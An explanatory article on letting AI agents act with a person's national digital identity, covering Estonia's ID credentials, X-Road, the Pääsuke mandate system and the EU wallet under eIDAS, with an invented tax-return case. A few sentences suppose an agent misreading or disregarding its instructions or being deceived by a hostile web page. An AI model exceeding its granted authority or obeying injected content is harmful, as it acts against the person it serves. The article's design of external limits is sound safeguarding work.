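# Scoping what AI agents may do with a citizen's national digital identity

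## Why is it a problem to let an AI agent use a person's national digital identity?

A national digital identity is a state-backed way for people to prove who they are online and act with legal effect, for instance to file a tax return, open a health record or sign a contract. Estonia puts cryptographic keys on the identity card that its citizens must hold. India's Aadhaar links a number to a resident's fingerprints and irises. The European Union requires its member states to offer a wallet, an app that holds identity data and signed statements about its owner. The designers of all three systems designed them for human users. People now want AI agents to do this paperwork for them, and the quickest way to do that is to let the agent log in as the person it works for.

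### Four functions of a digital identity

A digital identity does four separate things, which is easy to miss because one card and two PIN codes can serve for nearly everything it does.

Identifying means singling out one person among all others. In Estonia an eleven-digit personal code does this, and state registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. Knowing someone's code does not give access to anything, so Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares it to an address rather than a lock in *Built for Delegation*.

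Authenticating someone means checking their claim to be a particular person. RIA's *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), an overview from the country's Information System Authority, sets out the steps. The website sends the user's card or phone session data that include a single-use random number. The card or phone signs the data with a private key and returns the signature with a certificate, a file that ties the matching public key to a name and personal code. The website then checks that the certificate is still valid, that a trusted body issued it, and that the signature matches the data. If all of this holds, the website may assume that whoever is in the session controls the card or phone. The procedure establishes nothing more, so the result is the same whether the owner is at the keyboard or has passed the open session to a program.

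Authentication establishes who a party is, and authorisation decides what that party may do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), frames the authorisation decision as whether this agent may perform this action for this party at this time. When people log in to their own tax accounts, there is little left to decide, because the account is theirs and they may do everything in it. Treating a login as full permission is harmless as long as the person in the session is the owner.

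Signing binds a person to a document. An Estonian digital signature is a qualified electronic signature, the highest EU grade, and is legally equivalent to a handwritten one. The card has a separate key pair for signing, and users normally have a separate PIN for it.

### Acting for someone and acting as someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses other systems to carry out a task for someone. In Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Estonia's economy minister, Liina Vahtras, gave some everyday uses, such as going through emails, reviewing bank balances and phone plans, and finding a cheaper flight and buying the ticket, sometimes with the user's own card details.

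Software has filled in forms for people for decades without raising much of an identity problem. A click on a button clearly records what the user wanted. But an AI agent, as South points out, may get a scanned invoice and a voice message, and has to work out from these what to do and how far its authority extends. The user has approved a goal but not the steps the agent chooses to reach it.

Human helpers also choose their own steps, and Estonia has an established way to authorize them. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in to the tax board's portal under her own identity, not the owner's, and uses access rights that the company has granted her. This arrangement rests on a mandate, which is a record that one party may act for another. The mandate states who grants the authority, who receives it, and its scope, meaning the actions, data, amounts and period it covers. Scopes can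 be fine-grained. Ilves counted more than 191 separate permissions he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity for autonomous agents, writes the check as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, user *u* has authorised agent *a* to use permission *p* at time *t* if and only if:

- *a* belongs to *u*;
- a delegation (*u*, *a*, *p*, *t*_start, *t*_end) exists, with *t*_start ≤ *t* ≤ *t*_end;
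- *u* has not revoked that delegation.

Any limit on amounts or data has to be written into the permission *p*, so the check is only as precise as that wording. The service must also be able to tell *a* from *u*, because otherwise it has no reason to look for a delegation.

*RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging security tokens (the data records that programs present to gain access), distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and everyone understands that A is representing B, so the token can carry both names. Under impersonation, whoever receives the token cannot tell A from B. The accountant is a case of delegation, while an agent that logs in with its owner's Smart-ID, a phone-based Estonian credential, is a case of impersonation. According to Ilves, when the accountant acts, the authority, bank or company relying on the identity has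 a record that she is not the owner, of what the owner has allowed her to do, and of when her authority ends. When the agent does the same work, he writes, the systems "see only you".

Impersonation can be limited. Jones and colleagues allow for a token that names the person being impersonated but grants only a few rights, or works only once. An ordinary login to a person's own tax account has no such limits, so the agent can do whatever the owner can do there until the session ends.

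### What the agent gets with the login

AI agents are already using national digital identities. In March 2026 Stefano Amorelli, a computer engineer and community leader in e-Residency, Estonia's digital identity programme for foreigners, demonstrated a coding agent (an AI agent built to write and run programs) making Estonian tax payments. His open-source toolkit, *Estonia AI Kit*, gives a good idea of how an agent can do this. It contains one command-line program for the Tax and Customs Board and another for the bank LHV, plus instructions for the coding agent Claude Code on using them. The user starts a login and approves it by Smart-ID, in the tax board's case by scanning a QR code. The tax program can then list and display TSD declarations, the returns that employers file on wages. The bank program can read accounts and transactions and offers payments. The toolkit includes a notice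 that the programs "authenticate as you" and that sessions expire after about thirty minutes.

Here the keys stay where they were, a human approves each login, and nobody has broken into anything. This is about the mildest form of impersonation, yet the tax board and the bank still have no sign that software is choosing the steps. South finds the same gap well beyond Estonia, because services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's, so an investigator cannot later tell the two apart.

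It is worse to give the agent the PIN codes, or some other standing ability to use the keys. The agent could then log in at any time and, with the signing PIN, sign contracts that bind the user. The rules forbid sharing PINs. RIA lists keeping them confidential among the user's duties under the certificates' terms of use, and the Estonian Tax and Customs Board tells users on its login page, *Signing in to the e-services environment*, not to give their PINs to anyone. But a user who wants work done overnight, when no one is there to approve a login, has an obvious reason to ignore these rules.

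People share passwords with software all the time, and the damage is usually confined to one account. A national identity differs in two respects.

The first problem is how many services one credential can open. The Estonian ID card, Mobile-ID (keys on a phone's SIM card) and Smart-ID work in most cases equally well in all online services, whereas in other countries, RIA notes, banking and health care may each require their own credential. RIA's *Smart-ID+ introduced on 26 February for more secure login to state e-services* (2026) lists the state portal, the Health Portal, the tax board and the Social Insurance Board among the services. The same credentials are used for banking and contracts, and the ID card is also used for voting. Giving an agent the credential itself therefore exposes every service that accepts it, while giving it an open session at the tax board exposes only the tax account.

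The other difference is that the person cannot abandon the identity. Someone who regrets sharing a shop password can choose a new one, or close the account and open another. An Estonian's personal code normally stays the same for life, and the state changes it only in special cases, such as an error in the code or a change of sex. The keys can be replaced, but each card or phone credential has one certificate for login and one for signing, and the issuer can only revoke the two together. Cutting off an agent that has obtained the login key therefore also stops the owner from signing with that credential. RIA recommends holding several credentials of different types, partly for such cases.

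Replacing keys can also be slow when many people need it at once. On 30 August 2017, a researcher told Estonia about a flaw that let someone calculate a card's private key from its public one. The authorities began issuing cards with new certificates on 25 October and blocked the vulnerable cards' certificates on 3 November, about nine weeks after the warning. Holders then had to update their certificates online or at a police office before they could use the cards electronically again. The flaw did not involve agents, and the holders' personal codes had to stay the same.

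Impersonation is much harder to justify once an agent works unattended and can submit, pay or sign. The agent may misread its instructions or be deceived by a hostile web page, and the service cannot tell when extra caution is needed. Impersonation does have advantages, since it needs no new law, no register and no change at any receiving service, and the person who approved the login is an obvious one to hold responsible. The risk is probably small when an agent only reads last year's declarations while its owner watches. South concludes that delegated authority should replace impersonation. The Estonian government similarly wants to spare people from having to give AI assistants access to all their rights, services and data, according to its *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). On 12 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill for a separate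 "agent code", as Teige reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026).

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI systems, reports that there is no EU-wide identity framework or wallet for autonomous agents because the EU's rules, like those of most countries, assume that every party is a human or a legal entity.

### Mari's tax return

A small invented case makes it easier to compare systems. Mari lives in Estonia and wants an AI agent to deal with her income tax. She is willing to grant it this much:

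- it may read her tax data;
- it may fill in and submit her return;
- it may pay up to €300;
- it may not change the account that receives her refund;
- all of this ends on 30 April.

These wishes are ordinary, and the Government of Estonia gives similar examples: an agent that may only view data, only prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit.

If Mari logs in and passes the session to the agent, it gets far more access. A person logged in to the tax portal can submit any tax return or customs declaration, see past payments and official letters, draw up certificates that no tax is owing, and reschedule tax debts, according to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *For foreigners*. The ban on changing the refund account matters because an agent could stay within every other limit and still cost Mari her whole refund by entering a different account number. If the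 payment leaves Mari's bank account, the bank has to apply the €300 limit, and it can't do so if only the tax board has a record of the mandate.

Four tests follow from the case, and they apply equally to Estonia's mandates, the EU wallet and Aadhaar.

- Can the system name the agent? The tax board should be able to tell that Mari's agent submitted the return, and that it did so for Mari.
- Can the system limit the agent? It should accept the return and refuse a new refund account or a payment of €301. An instruction in the agent's prompt does not count, since the agent may misread or disregard it. The refusal has to come from outside the agent.
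- Can the system stop the agent? The authority should lapse after 30 April without anyone having to remember it. Mari should also be able to end it on 10 April, and keep her own login and signature when she does.
- Can the system show afterwards what the agent did? If the refund goes astray in June, the records should establish whether Mari or the agent changed the account, and under which authority.

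A borrowed login does badly on all four. The tax board sees only Mari and can't tell that an agent is acting for her. The only limit on the agent is that the session expires, after about half an hour in Amorelli's toolkit. Mari can close the session early, but if the agent has her keys, she has to revoke her own certificates to cut off its access. The logs attribute everything the agent does to her.

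Identifying the agent comes first because a service cannot refuse the agent something that it allows Mari unless it can tell the two apart. But the agent's authority also needs limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical proposals, separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the agent's authority. A system could bind identities perfectly, with the agent's own identifier on every request and a complete log, and still let the agent redirect Mari's refund.

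## How do people already act for one another in Estonia's digital state?

An Estonian accountant who files a client's taxes under her own login relies on four layers: a personal code for every resident, credentials that prove whose code it is, a network called X-Road that carries queries between organisations, and mandates that let one party act for another. Programs send most of the queries on X-Road, so the Estonian state is used to dealing with software, but only software that belongs to an organisation.

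### The code and the keys

Ilves describes a table of mandates with two columns of codes, one for the grantor and one for the recipient. People are identified by their personal code (*isikukood*) and companies by their eight-digit number in the business register. The personal code is not secret, so a company owner can type in the accountant's. It is also not tied to one credential, so the mandate remains valid after someone loses a card or changes phones.

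Estonians use an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, with PINs, to prove that a personal identification code is theirs. According to Ilves, they use these tools to log in nearly 500 million times and make more than 100 million digital signatures each year.

Most government services use TARA, the state's authentication service, to log users in. In a worked example in RIA's *Description of X-Road services provided by Pääsuke*, TARA returns the user's name, date of birth and personal code to the service. After that, it no longer matters which card or phone the user logged in with, and any check of a mandate starts from the personal code.

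### How X-Road carries a query

X-Road is software for exchanging data between organisations, and Estonia calls its own installation X-tee. It carries several billion queries a year. Suppose a city's kindergarten portal needs a parent's home address from the population register. X-Road's *Message Protocol v4.0* (2023) and X-Road's *Member Communication Use Case Model* describe the route such a query takes:

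1. The portal writes a request. The header names the client (the city, or one particular system of the city's) and the service it wants to use. It also holds a unique message number, and it may hold a user and a case number.
2. The portal sends the request to the city's security server, a gateway between the city's own systems and X-Road. This server signs the request with the city's key and sends it to the population register's security server.
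3. The register's security server checks the signature, and checks whether the register has opened this service to this client. If not, the request stops here.
4. The register looks up the address and writes a reply, copying the header fields of the request unchanged.
5. The register's security server adds a hash of the request, which is a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone had altered the request. It signs the reply and sends it back.
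6. The city's security server verifies the hash and passes the reply to the portal.

The hash lets the city later prove that the register returned a certain record in response to a certain query. The access rights in step 3 are granted to the client system, one service at a time. For instance, an organisation that wants to look up mandates has to ask RIA to allow queries from its system. X-Road's *Message Transport Protocol* covers the stretch between the two security servers, and the city decides how its portal logs the parent in.

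The parent has no key in this exchange. The message can still name people, but only on the city's word:

| Field | What it holds | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The organisation or system sending the request | The client organisation, by a signature that the other security server checks |
| User (optional) | The code of the person whose action started the request | The client organisation alone |
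| Represented party (optional) | The code, and possibly the class, of a party for whom the client is sending the request | The client organisation alone |

The client fills in the user field as plain text. RIA requires the field when a person is behind a query about mandates, but uses it only for logs, not for access checks. A background process may leave it out.

The represented-party field comes from an extension that X-Road (2022) documents for portals serving other institutions, some of which cannot become X-Road members. The institution starts the query and gets the result, but the organisation behind the portal signs the request. The field cannot hold a mandate, an end date or the represented party's signature. The sample message names a government body as the client, a company as the represented party and a user identified by a personal code, but only the client signs it.

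The city could give the receiving service better evidence that the parent had logged in by attaching a signed token from the login service. Another X-Road extension provides a standard place for security tokens. X-Road only delivers the token, so the two organisations have to agree on what it contains and who checks it.

So X-Road establishes that the city may use the address service. It does not establish that this parent was at the portal, or that a grandmother who logged in may act for the parent. The portal or the register has to check that above X-Road, using other records. (The protocol does mention physical persons as a possible class of member, so a citizen could conceivably send her own signed queries, but people normally go through an organisation's portal.)

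Relying on what the client reports seems reasonable as long as the clients are known organisations bound by agreements. But it doesn't help the register detect an AI agent, because if the parent passes an open session to an agent, the portal will send the same client name and personal code as before.

### Mandates in tax, banking and health care

Many services keep their own lists of who may act for whom, and the tax board's permissions are the most detailed example. Banks do something similar for company accounts, where one employee may only view the account, another may prepare payments, and a board member has to approve anything above a set amount. Estonian banks already enforce limits like Mari's €300 limit on human users.

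In health care, a parent can see a child's prescriptions, and an adult can manage an elderly parent's affairs through the Health Portal's representation functions. The two cases can have quite different legal sources, though they may look alike on the screen. *Keskse volituste haldamise süsteemi Pääsuke jätkuarendus (eraisikupoolne volitamine)* (Ratnik, Kinkar and Roosve, 2026), a legal opinion for the economy ministry, separates mandates from representation that follows from the law. People grant mandates by their own declaration and decide the scope. A parent's authority comes from custody and a guardian's from a court order, and the law sets the limits of both.

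Those limits are hard to record in a database. The population register shows that a guardianship exists, but its extent has to be read from the court order. Ratnik and colleagues advise RIA to give a guardian no access to the ward's data if it knows the guardianship is partial but cannot establish its limits. The same caution would make sense for an agent whose permissions existed only as a paragraph of instructions.

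### Pääsuke, the central system for mandates

When each service keeps its own list of mandates, a company has to check every service to find out who may act for it. RIA's *Description of X-Road services offered to Pääsuke* notes that when an employee leaves, often nobody removes that person's mandates. RIA's solution is Pääsuke (Estonian for "swallow"), a section of the state portal eesti.ee. There, representatives of companies and institutions can view, grant, change and revoke mandates in the connected services, according to RIA's *Central authorisations management information system Pääsuke*. RIA also planned for the employment register to alert Pääsuke eleven days after someone left a company. Pääsuke would then look for leftover mandates and email the company. RIA had not yet built this when it last revised the specification, in August 2024.

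An entry in Pääsuke names the person or company granting the mandate, the recipient and a role. It can also include a start date, an end date and a right to pass the mandate on. The grantor must pick the role from a list. Each connected service defines its own roles, and Pääsuke does not store what a role allows. One role for e-File, the online system for court proceedings, lets the recipient do everything there in the company's name except manage mandates. A grantor can give narrower powers only if the service has created a narrower role.

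The rules for passing on a mandate are stricter than those for granting one. An accounting firm that has received a client's mandate can pass it to the employee who does the books. The firm may leave out roles or choose an earlier end date, but it may not add roles or extend the period. If the client withdraws the firm's mandate, the service must end the employee's mandate in the same transaction. Recipients can also give up mandates. Ratnik and colleagues want private individuals to be able to do this too, partly because someone might harass a public figure by sending them many unwanted mandates.

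A service can keep its mandates in its own database and let Pääsuke display and manage them there, or it can store them in Pääsuke, as RIA's *Documentation for the developer implementing the integration with Pääsuke* (2024) explains. If it stores them in Pääsuke, it checks them over X-Road after each login:

1. The service sends the user's personal code to Pääsuke and gets back the people and companies that the user may represent.
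2. The service adds the user's own name, which Pääsuke does not return, and shows the list under the question "Who would you like to represent?"
3. If the user picks someone else, the service sends both codes and gets back the roles that the user currently holds for that party. Expired mandates and mandates that have not started do not appear.
4. The service applies its own rules on what each role permits.

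Pääsuke originally had no legal provision of its own. RIA ran it as part of managing the state portal, under the Public Information Act and a government regulation that lists a system for access rights among the portal's components. On 18 February 2026 parliament passed an amendment to the Act that creates a database for mandates and for people's consents to data sharing. The database's purposes include checking whether a mandate exists and how far it extends, and letting people manage their mandates in one place. The amendment also lists the personal data that RIA may process, such as names, personal codes, roles and periods of validity. An implementing regulation is to settle the details, according to RIA's April 2026 Q&A, *Keskne volituste haldamise süsteem Pääsuke*.

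Under Estonia's civil code, a mandate arises from the grantor's declaration, which Pääsuke only transmits and displays. RIA does not check whether the mandate is valid or what its limits are. Ratnik and colleagues conclude that the receiving service has to make its own legal assessment, and that an entry may not reflect a valid mandate. They give the example of transactions that need a notary. Pääsuke supports digital signatures, including joint ones where several board members must sign, but it can't meet the notarial form requirement, so a mandate granted there for such a transaction would be void.

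Private individuals can still make only limited use of Pääsuke. In February 2026, companies could authorise people and other companies, and people could authorise companies, but one private person could not authorise another. RIA listed person-to-person mandates among its possible developments for 2026. Its Pääsuke page, updated in September, still describes a system for companies and institutions.

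The list of connected services had thirteen entries in April 2026, including the state portal, the state mailbox, the portal for annual reports, the Health Insurance Fund, the Health Board, the agricultural registers, the land authority and the grid operator Elering. The tax board was not on the list, though it planned to connect during the year. Mari therefore could not have used Pääsuke to let her brother do her tax return, for two reasons, and would have had to use the tax board's own permissions.

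### Could Mari name her agent as the recipient?

Suppose the tax board has connected and Mari tries to enter her agent where she would otherwise enter an accountant. Part of the system could probably accept the agent. For mandates that services keep in their own databases, RIA provides four types of party: natural person, legal person, "other" and "unknown". The identifier can be any URI, not just a national code. URI is a broad format that covers email addresses, phone numbers and randomly generated codes. The tax board could generate a code for Mari's agent, label it "other" and send the mandate to Pääsuke for display.

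Mari could not create that mandate herself in the ordinary way. The *User Guide for Managing Authorizations for Background Checks of Vital Service Providers*, from the state's registers centre (RIK), describes the process for one set of roles. The grantor searches for the recipient, a natural person or legal entity, by personal code or registry code. An agent has neither, and random codes would also fail in the queries that services send to Pääsuke, where both parties' identifiers must begin with a two-letter country code.

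An agent's identifier would also have to stay the same from one session to the next. This is already a problem for some people who log in with an identity from another EU country. Their identifiers can change with every request, so RIA recommends that services return an empty list of mandates for them. An agent that got a new identifier with each software update would similarly lose its mandates.

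The login is a bigger obstacle. Every check of a user's mandates begins with the code that TARA returns, and an agent has no credential of its own. If it uses Mari's Smart-ID, TARA returns Mari's code, and the tax board opens her account without checking for a mandate, even if she has written one.

Naming an AI agent as a representative in Pääsuke would also raise a legal problem. According to Ratnik and colleagues, a mandate granted there takes effect when the representative receives the grantor's declaration, and its meaning depends on how the representative should have understood it. Both rules depend on the representative being able to receive and understand a declaration. Software is neither a natural nor a legal person, so an entry naming an agent would probably show a mandate that does not exist in civil law.

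Estonia has a pattern close to what Mari needs. RIA describes a sample role for machine-to-machine queries, in which Big Company AS authorises Small Company OÜ, a software provider, to query a service on its behalf. Small Company's system sends a request over X-Road under its own name. The service checks Pääsuke and answers if Big Company has granted the role. No human has to log in, and the service can tell the two companies apart.

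Mari could in principle authorise the company that runs her agent, since Pääsuke lets people authorise companies. The sample role accepts only companies as grantors, so the tax board would have to define a role that individuals can grant. The tax board would then see that someone other than Mari was acting and could refuse anything the role didn't cover. Mari could withdraw the mandate without changing her own keys. This is much better than a borrowed login, and the tax board could hold the company to its agreements.

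But the mandate would name the company, not the agent. The tax board could not tell Mari's agent from the company's other agents or its staff unless the company identified them. If Mari runs the agent on her own laptop, there is no company to authorise. The planned agent code would give such software an identifier linked to her. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the agency's Aruait project, which began in May 2026 and is working on how services could verify an agent's authority.

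## Can the EU's digital identity wallet show that someone, or something, acts for its holder?

Estonia's mandates are of little use abroad. A tax office in Portugal does not query Pääsuke, so anyone acting for Mari there would have to bring proof of their authority. The EU's digital identity wallet may one day carry such proof, since under EU law its signed statements can cover a power to represent someone. It is much less clear whether they can cover an AI agent's power to do so.

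The wallet's legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS. It originally dealt with recognising electronic identities and signatures across borders, and an amendment (Regulation 2024/1183) added the wallet in 2024. Every member state must provide at least one wallet, which is free for individuals and voluntary to use. Public services that require an electronic login must accept wallets from all member states. From the end of 2027, banks, telecom operators and other larger companies that need strong authentication must also accept them if the user asks.

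### Which countries have delivered

The first implementing acts (the Commission's detailed rules) took effect on 24 December 2024, and member states had 24 months from then, as RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* explains. The deadline is therefore 24 December 2026, and most states will miss it.

Three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), an online tracker that includes ten countries outside the EU, counted three wallets in production and eight public pilots on 26 October. It lists Denmark and Italy as "live / pending" and notes that Denmark's AltID does not yet have all the functions of an EU wallet. Romania had launched its ROWallet by early September, according to *Europe’s digital ID wallets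 move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026). Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027.

Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, expects practically no country to meet the deadline and Latvia to launch its own wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). An estimate of three countries may also be right, because publishing an app differs from certifying a wallet. eIDAS requires certification, and Ozols said the Commission was still working on the requirements. In early 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency knew of no deployed or certified wallet, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. RIA expected three states, which had applied for official approval by May, to have certified wallets by the end of the year.

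So there is hardly any practical experience yet, and arguments about agents and the wallet rest mostly on legal texts and specifications.

### One presentation, step by step

Suppose Estonia's wallet is available and Mari uses it to log in to the tax board.

1. The tax board's website sends her wallet a request for her name and personal code. The usual protocol for this is OpenID4VP, as GovStack's *Architecture Considerations for the Wallet* describes. An access certificate comes with the request and proves who is asking.
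2. The wallet verifies the access certificate. Every receiving service has to register in its own member state and list the data it intends to request, and it may not ask for anything else. If the tax board also has a registration certificate, which contains this list, the wallet can compare the request with it and warn Mari about anything extra.
3. The wallet shows Mari who is asking and for what. She approves, and unlocks the wallet's keys with a PIN or fingerprint.
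4. The wallet sends the approved data and nothing else, with signatures that prove where they came from.
5. The tax board verifies the signatures and checks that the data are still valid.

The check in step 2 doesn't work everywhere, because member states must issue access certificates but may opt out of registration certificates. The wallet can always identify who is asking, but where a state has opted out, it has no easy way to check what they registered for. epicenter.works' *eIDAS* (2026), a digital rights group's analysis of draft implementing acts, warns that a company could establish itself in such a state and ask for more data than it registered for without the wallet alerting the user. This would matter even more if an agent gave the approvals. Mari might wonder why a shoe shop wants her place of birth, but an agent with a rule to approve whatever the service has registered for would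 have nothing to compare the request with.

Sending only some of the data in step 4 takes preparation by the issuer. In mdoc, a format that comes from the standard for mobile driving licences, the issuer draws a random number *r_i* for each attribute *i* and computes a hash:

*h_i* = H(*r_i*, *name_i*, *value_i*)

It then signs the list *h_1*, …, *h_n* together with the wallet's public key and an expiry date. To disclose an attribute, the wallet sends the attribute's name and value, *r_i* and the signed list. The tax board recomputes the hash and looks for it in the list. The remaining hashes reveal nothing about the other attributes. Without the random numbers, someone could find Mari's birth date by hashing every possible date until one matched.

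The wallet also signs data from the current session with its private key. This ties the presentation to one wallet and one request, so a copy of the presentation won't work at any other service. The key is kept in secure hardware, either in the phone or on a remote server, where software can use it but not copy it.

The tax board then knows that someone able to unlock Mari's wallet approved the login. As with Smart-ID, it does not know who uses the session afterwards.

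### What eIDAS means by representation

In 2014 the European Union defined electronic identification as using data that uniquely represent a natural person, a legal person, or "a natural person representing a legal person". The last case covers a board member who logs in for a company. The 2024 amendment added representing "another natural person", which covers a daughter who logs in for her father. The definitions of person identification data and of a wallet's user cover the same cases.

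The eIDAS definition is narrower than what Estonia already allows, because the representative must always be a natural person. Pääsuke lets Mari authorise an accounting firm, but under the eIDAS definition the firm could identify itself only as a firm, and one of its employees would have to appear as the representative. Software does not fit the definition, since the mandatory identification data for a natural person include a family name, a date and place of birth, and a nationality.

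Annex VI is less restrictive. It lists facts that qualified trust service providers, the supervised companies that issue the highest grade of certificates and attestations, must be able to check against public registers when a user asks. Item 9 is "Powers and mandates to represent natural or legal persons", which doesn't specify who the representative must be. The regulation also defines an attribute to include a right or permission of a person "or of an object". An attestation that a certain program may file Mari's tax return therefore seems compatible with the text, although the drafters probably had things like vehicles in mind when they included objects.

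Qualified attestations also have most of the fields that an agent's mandate would need. These include the entity the attestation refers to, the attribute and its scope (where applicable), the start and end dates, and where to check whether the attestation is still valid.

But item 9 only helps with mandates that already exist in a public register. It does not oblige a country to let private individuals grant mandates. eIDAS also does not affect national law on the validity of contracts, so a genuine attestation can describe a mandate that has no legal effect. Estonia would face this problem immediately, because Pääsuke is the obvious register to check against and RIA does not vet its entries.

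The technical specifications have developed more slowly than the law. Version 1.7 of the EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Architecture and Reference Framework*, the common blueprint for national wallets, still listed one person representing another as a topic to be developed. Version 3.0, published in 2026, incorporates implementing acts that the Commission amended in July. According to Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0*, the new version adds conformance tests, a description of the different roles of services that receive wallet data, and refined rules for exchanges between two wallets. The article does not mention representation or agents.

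Exchanges between wallets don't get around this. If Mari sent her data to her brother's wallet, he would know the data but couldn't present them as the holder, because the issuer tied them to a key in her wallet.

### Where an agent might fit

*Agentic commerce and digital identity*, a blog post by the technology company Izertis, describes a working group on agents and shopping that is considering whether an agent should count as a receiving service, an intermediary, or the holder of some kind of mandate. Amazon, Google, Visa and Mastercard took part in the group's first in-person session, and the group plans to report to the Commission. An agent could also operate the person's own wallet. The options compare as follows for Mari's tax return.

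| Role of the agent | Whom the tax board sees | Can the agent act while Mari is asleep? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving service or intermediary | Mari | No, because she has to approve each request |
| Holder of a mandate attestation | The agent or its company, acting for Mari | Yes, within the mandate |
| Operator of Mari's wallet | Mari | Only if the agent can unlock the wallet |

### The agent as a receiving service

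A receiving service must be a natural or legal person, so an agent cannot register as one, but the company that runs it can. Mari's wallet would then show her the company's name and the data it wants, and she could approve or refuse. (If she runs the agent on her own laptop, she would have to register herself in order to request data from her own wallet, which is hardly what the legislators intended.)

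This gives the agent reliable data about Mari but no authority to act for her. The presentation proves to the company who she is, and the company can't reuse it at the tax board because the wallet's signature covers only the session with the company.

An intermediary passes requests between a wallet and a receiving service. Under eIDAS it acts on behalf of the service, so the role would suit a shop's agent better than Mari's, which is supposed to work for her. Intermediaries also must not store the content of transactions, which would be awkward for an agent that has to keep a record of what it filed. The drafts that epicenter.works examined would have let intermediaries skip registering their intended uses, so users might not have known whose registration a request relied on.

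The wallet can still be useful when an agent acts for its holder. In Izertis's example, a customer asks an agent to buy food and drink for a party of 20. If the order includes alcohol, the shop needs proof of age. The agent could fill the basket and pass on the shop's request, the customer would approve it in her wallet, and the proof would go straight to the shop. The agent never needs the customer's keys or even her birth date. This leaves the decision to share proof of age with the customer, and it probably needs no change in the law. The working group has yet to settle whether an agent can trigger such a request in the middle of a conversation without disrupting the purchase.

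But approving each request protects Mari only while she pays attention. If an agent triggered thirty requests a day, she would soon start approving them without reading.

### The agent as holder of a mandate

A mandate attestation is the closest match to what Mari wants. If a company runs her agent, a trust service provider could issue the company an attestation that it may submit Mari's tax return and pay up to €300 until 30 April. The company would present this with its own identification, and the tax board could see who is acting, for whom and within what limits. Ending the attestation would not affect Mari's own wallet.

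User approval and device-bound keys cause less trouble when a company holds the wallet, because the company is the user and the keys are its own. eIDAS requires that presentations happen "under the sole control of the user". A company that programs its wallet to present one attestation to one authority is arguably exercising that control, since companies have always had to act through someone or something else. This interpretation is not settled law.

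The citizens' wallet suits companies poorly in other ways too, and the Commission has proposed a separate European Business Wallet. Identity Week's *EU Commission publishes proposal for business wallet* describes the new wallet as a complement to the citizens' wallet, whose purpose for legal persons is still not fully defined. Digdir's *EU Business Wallet*, a set of slides from Norway's digitalisation agency, treats managing access rights as a key capability of business wallets. The agency wants companies to be able to authorise outside systems, such as AI agents, to use the wallet, and calls this a prerequisite for automated use. The Commission's proposal was still under negotiation in February 2026, when a Council working party collected comments. One of the working party's papers, Council of the EU's *European Business Wallets* (2026), contains Italy's comments on a compromise text.

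GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the legal entity identifiers that companies use in financial markets, proposes a more specific form of such a mandate. With "Agent Mandate Credentials", an agent could prove its own identity, the authority it has received and its link to an organisation. Unlike Estonia's company-to-company mandates, these credentials would distinguish one agent from another. They are meant for organisations, so they wouldn't help someone in Mari's position unless a company acted as an intermediary between her and the agent.

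If Mari's agent runs on her laptop, the attestation would have to name the software itself. That is technically straightforward, since the agent gets its own key pair and the attestation contains the public key. Mari could produce something similar without a trust service provider, because every wallet must let its holder make qualified electronic signatures free of charge. She could sign a statement that the program holding a certain key may file her 2026 return. Any service in the EU could verify her signature and then ask the agent to prove that it has the key.

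However, the tax board would have no duty to act on this statement and no software that could read it. eIDAS guarantees that other countries recognise Mari's signature, but whether a program can represent her depends on national law. Only natural and legal persons can be users under eIDAS, so an agent could not have its own EU wallet, though it could hold the attestation in other software.

### The agent as operator of Mari's wallet

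Letting the agent operate Mari's wallet needs no new attestation and no change at the tax board. But the agent would then be impersonating Mari, which is harder to do with the wallet than with a password.

Device-bound keys prevent an agent from copying Mari's keys and using them in a data centre, but they don't prevent an agent from using her phone. Promon's *The runtime challenge for EUDI Wallets*, a blog post by a company that sells app protection, notes that the architecture framework makes wallet providers responsible for checking that each copy of the app is genuine and for acting when it is compromised. Such checks are designed to detect altered apps and phones whose built-in security restrictions have been removed. An agent that taps the buttons of an unaltered app on an ordinary phone might well pass them. It would still have to unlock the keys, and a PIN is a much weaker barrier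 than a fingerprint because Mari can tell the agent her PIN.

Whether Mari may do so depends on the "sole control" rule, which the European Union applies to actions including selecting, combining, sharing and presenting data. On a strict reading, she has to make each of these choices herself. On a more lenient reading, she stays in control if she sets the rules and software on her own device carries them out, just as someone who sets up a standing order still controls their bank account. I would not rely much on the lenient reading for an AI agent, since the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal. That reading does not work at all for an agent hosted by a company, because the company can then also make the wallet present data.

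The rule for signatures is worded differently. A signatory must be a natural person, so an agent can't sign in its own name. For a qualified signature, it must also be highly certain that the signatory "can" keep the use of the keys under sole control. The word "can" makes this a test of how the keys are set up rather than of each signature. The signatory doesn't have to hold the keys physically, because qualified providers may keep them on a server and use them at the signatory's request. The signing device must not prevent the signatory from seeing the document before signing, but she doesn't have to read it.

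Mari can therefore let the agent prepare her return and then sign it herself, which is lawful and probably the best way to use the wallet for anything important. If she gives the agent her signing PIN instead, the tax board's software will accept the signature, because the calculation gives the same result whoever enters the PIN. But the signature is qualified only if it met the sole-control requirement when it was made. Either side could later dispute whether it did, and who bears the loss would then depend on the liability rules.

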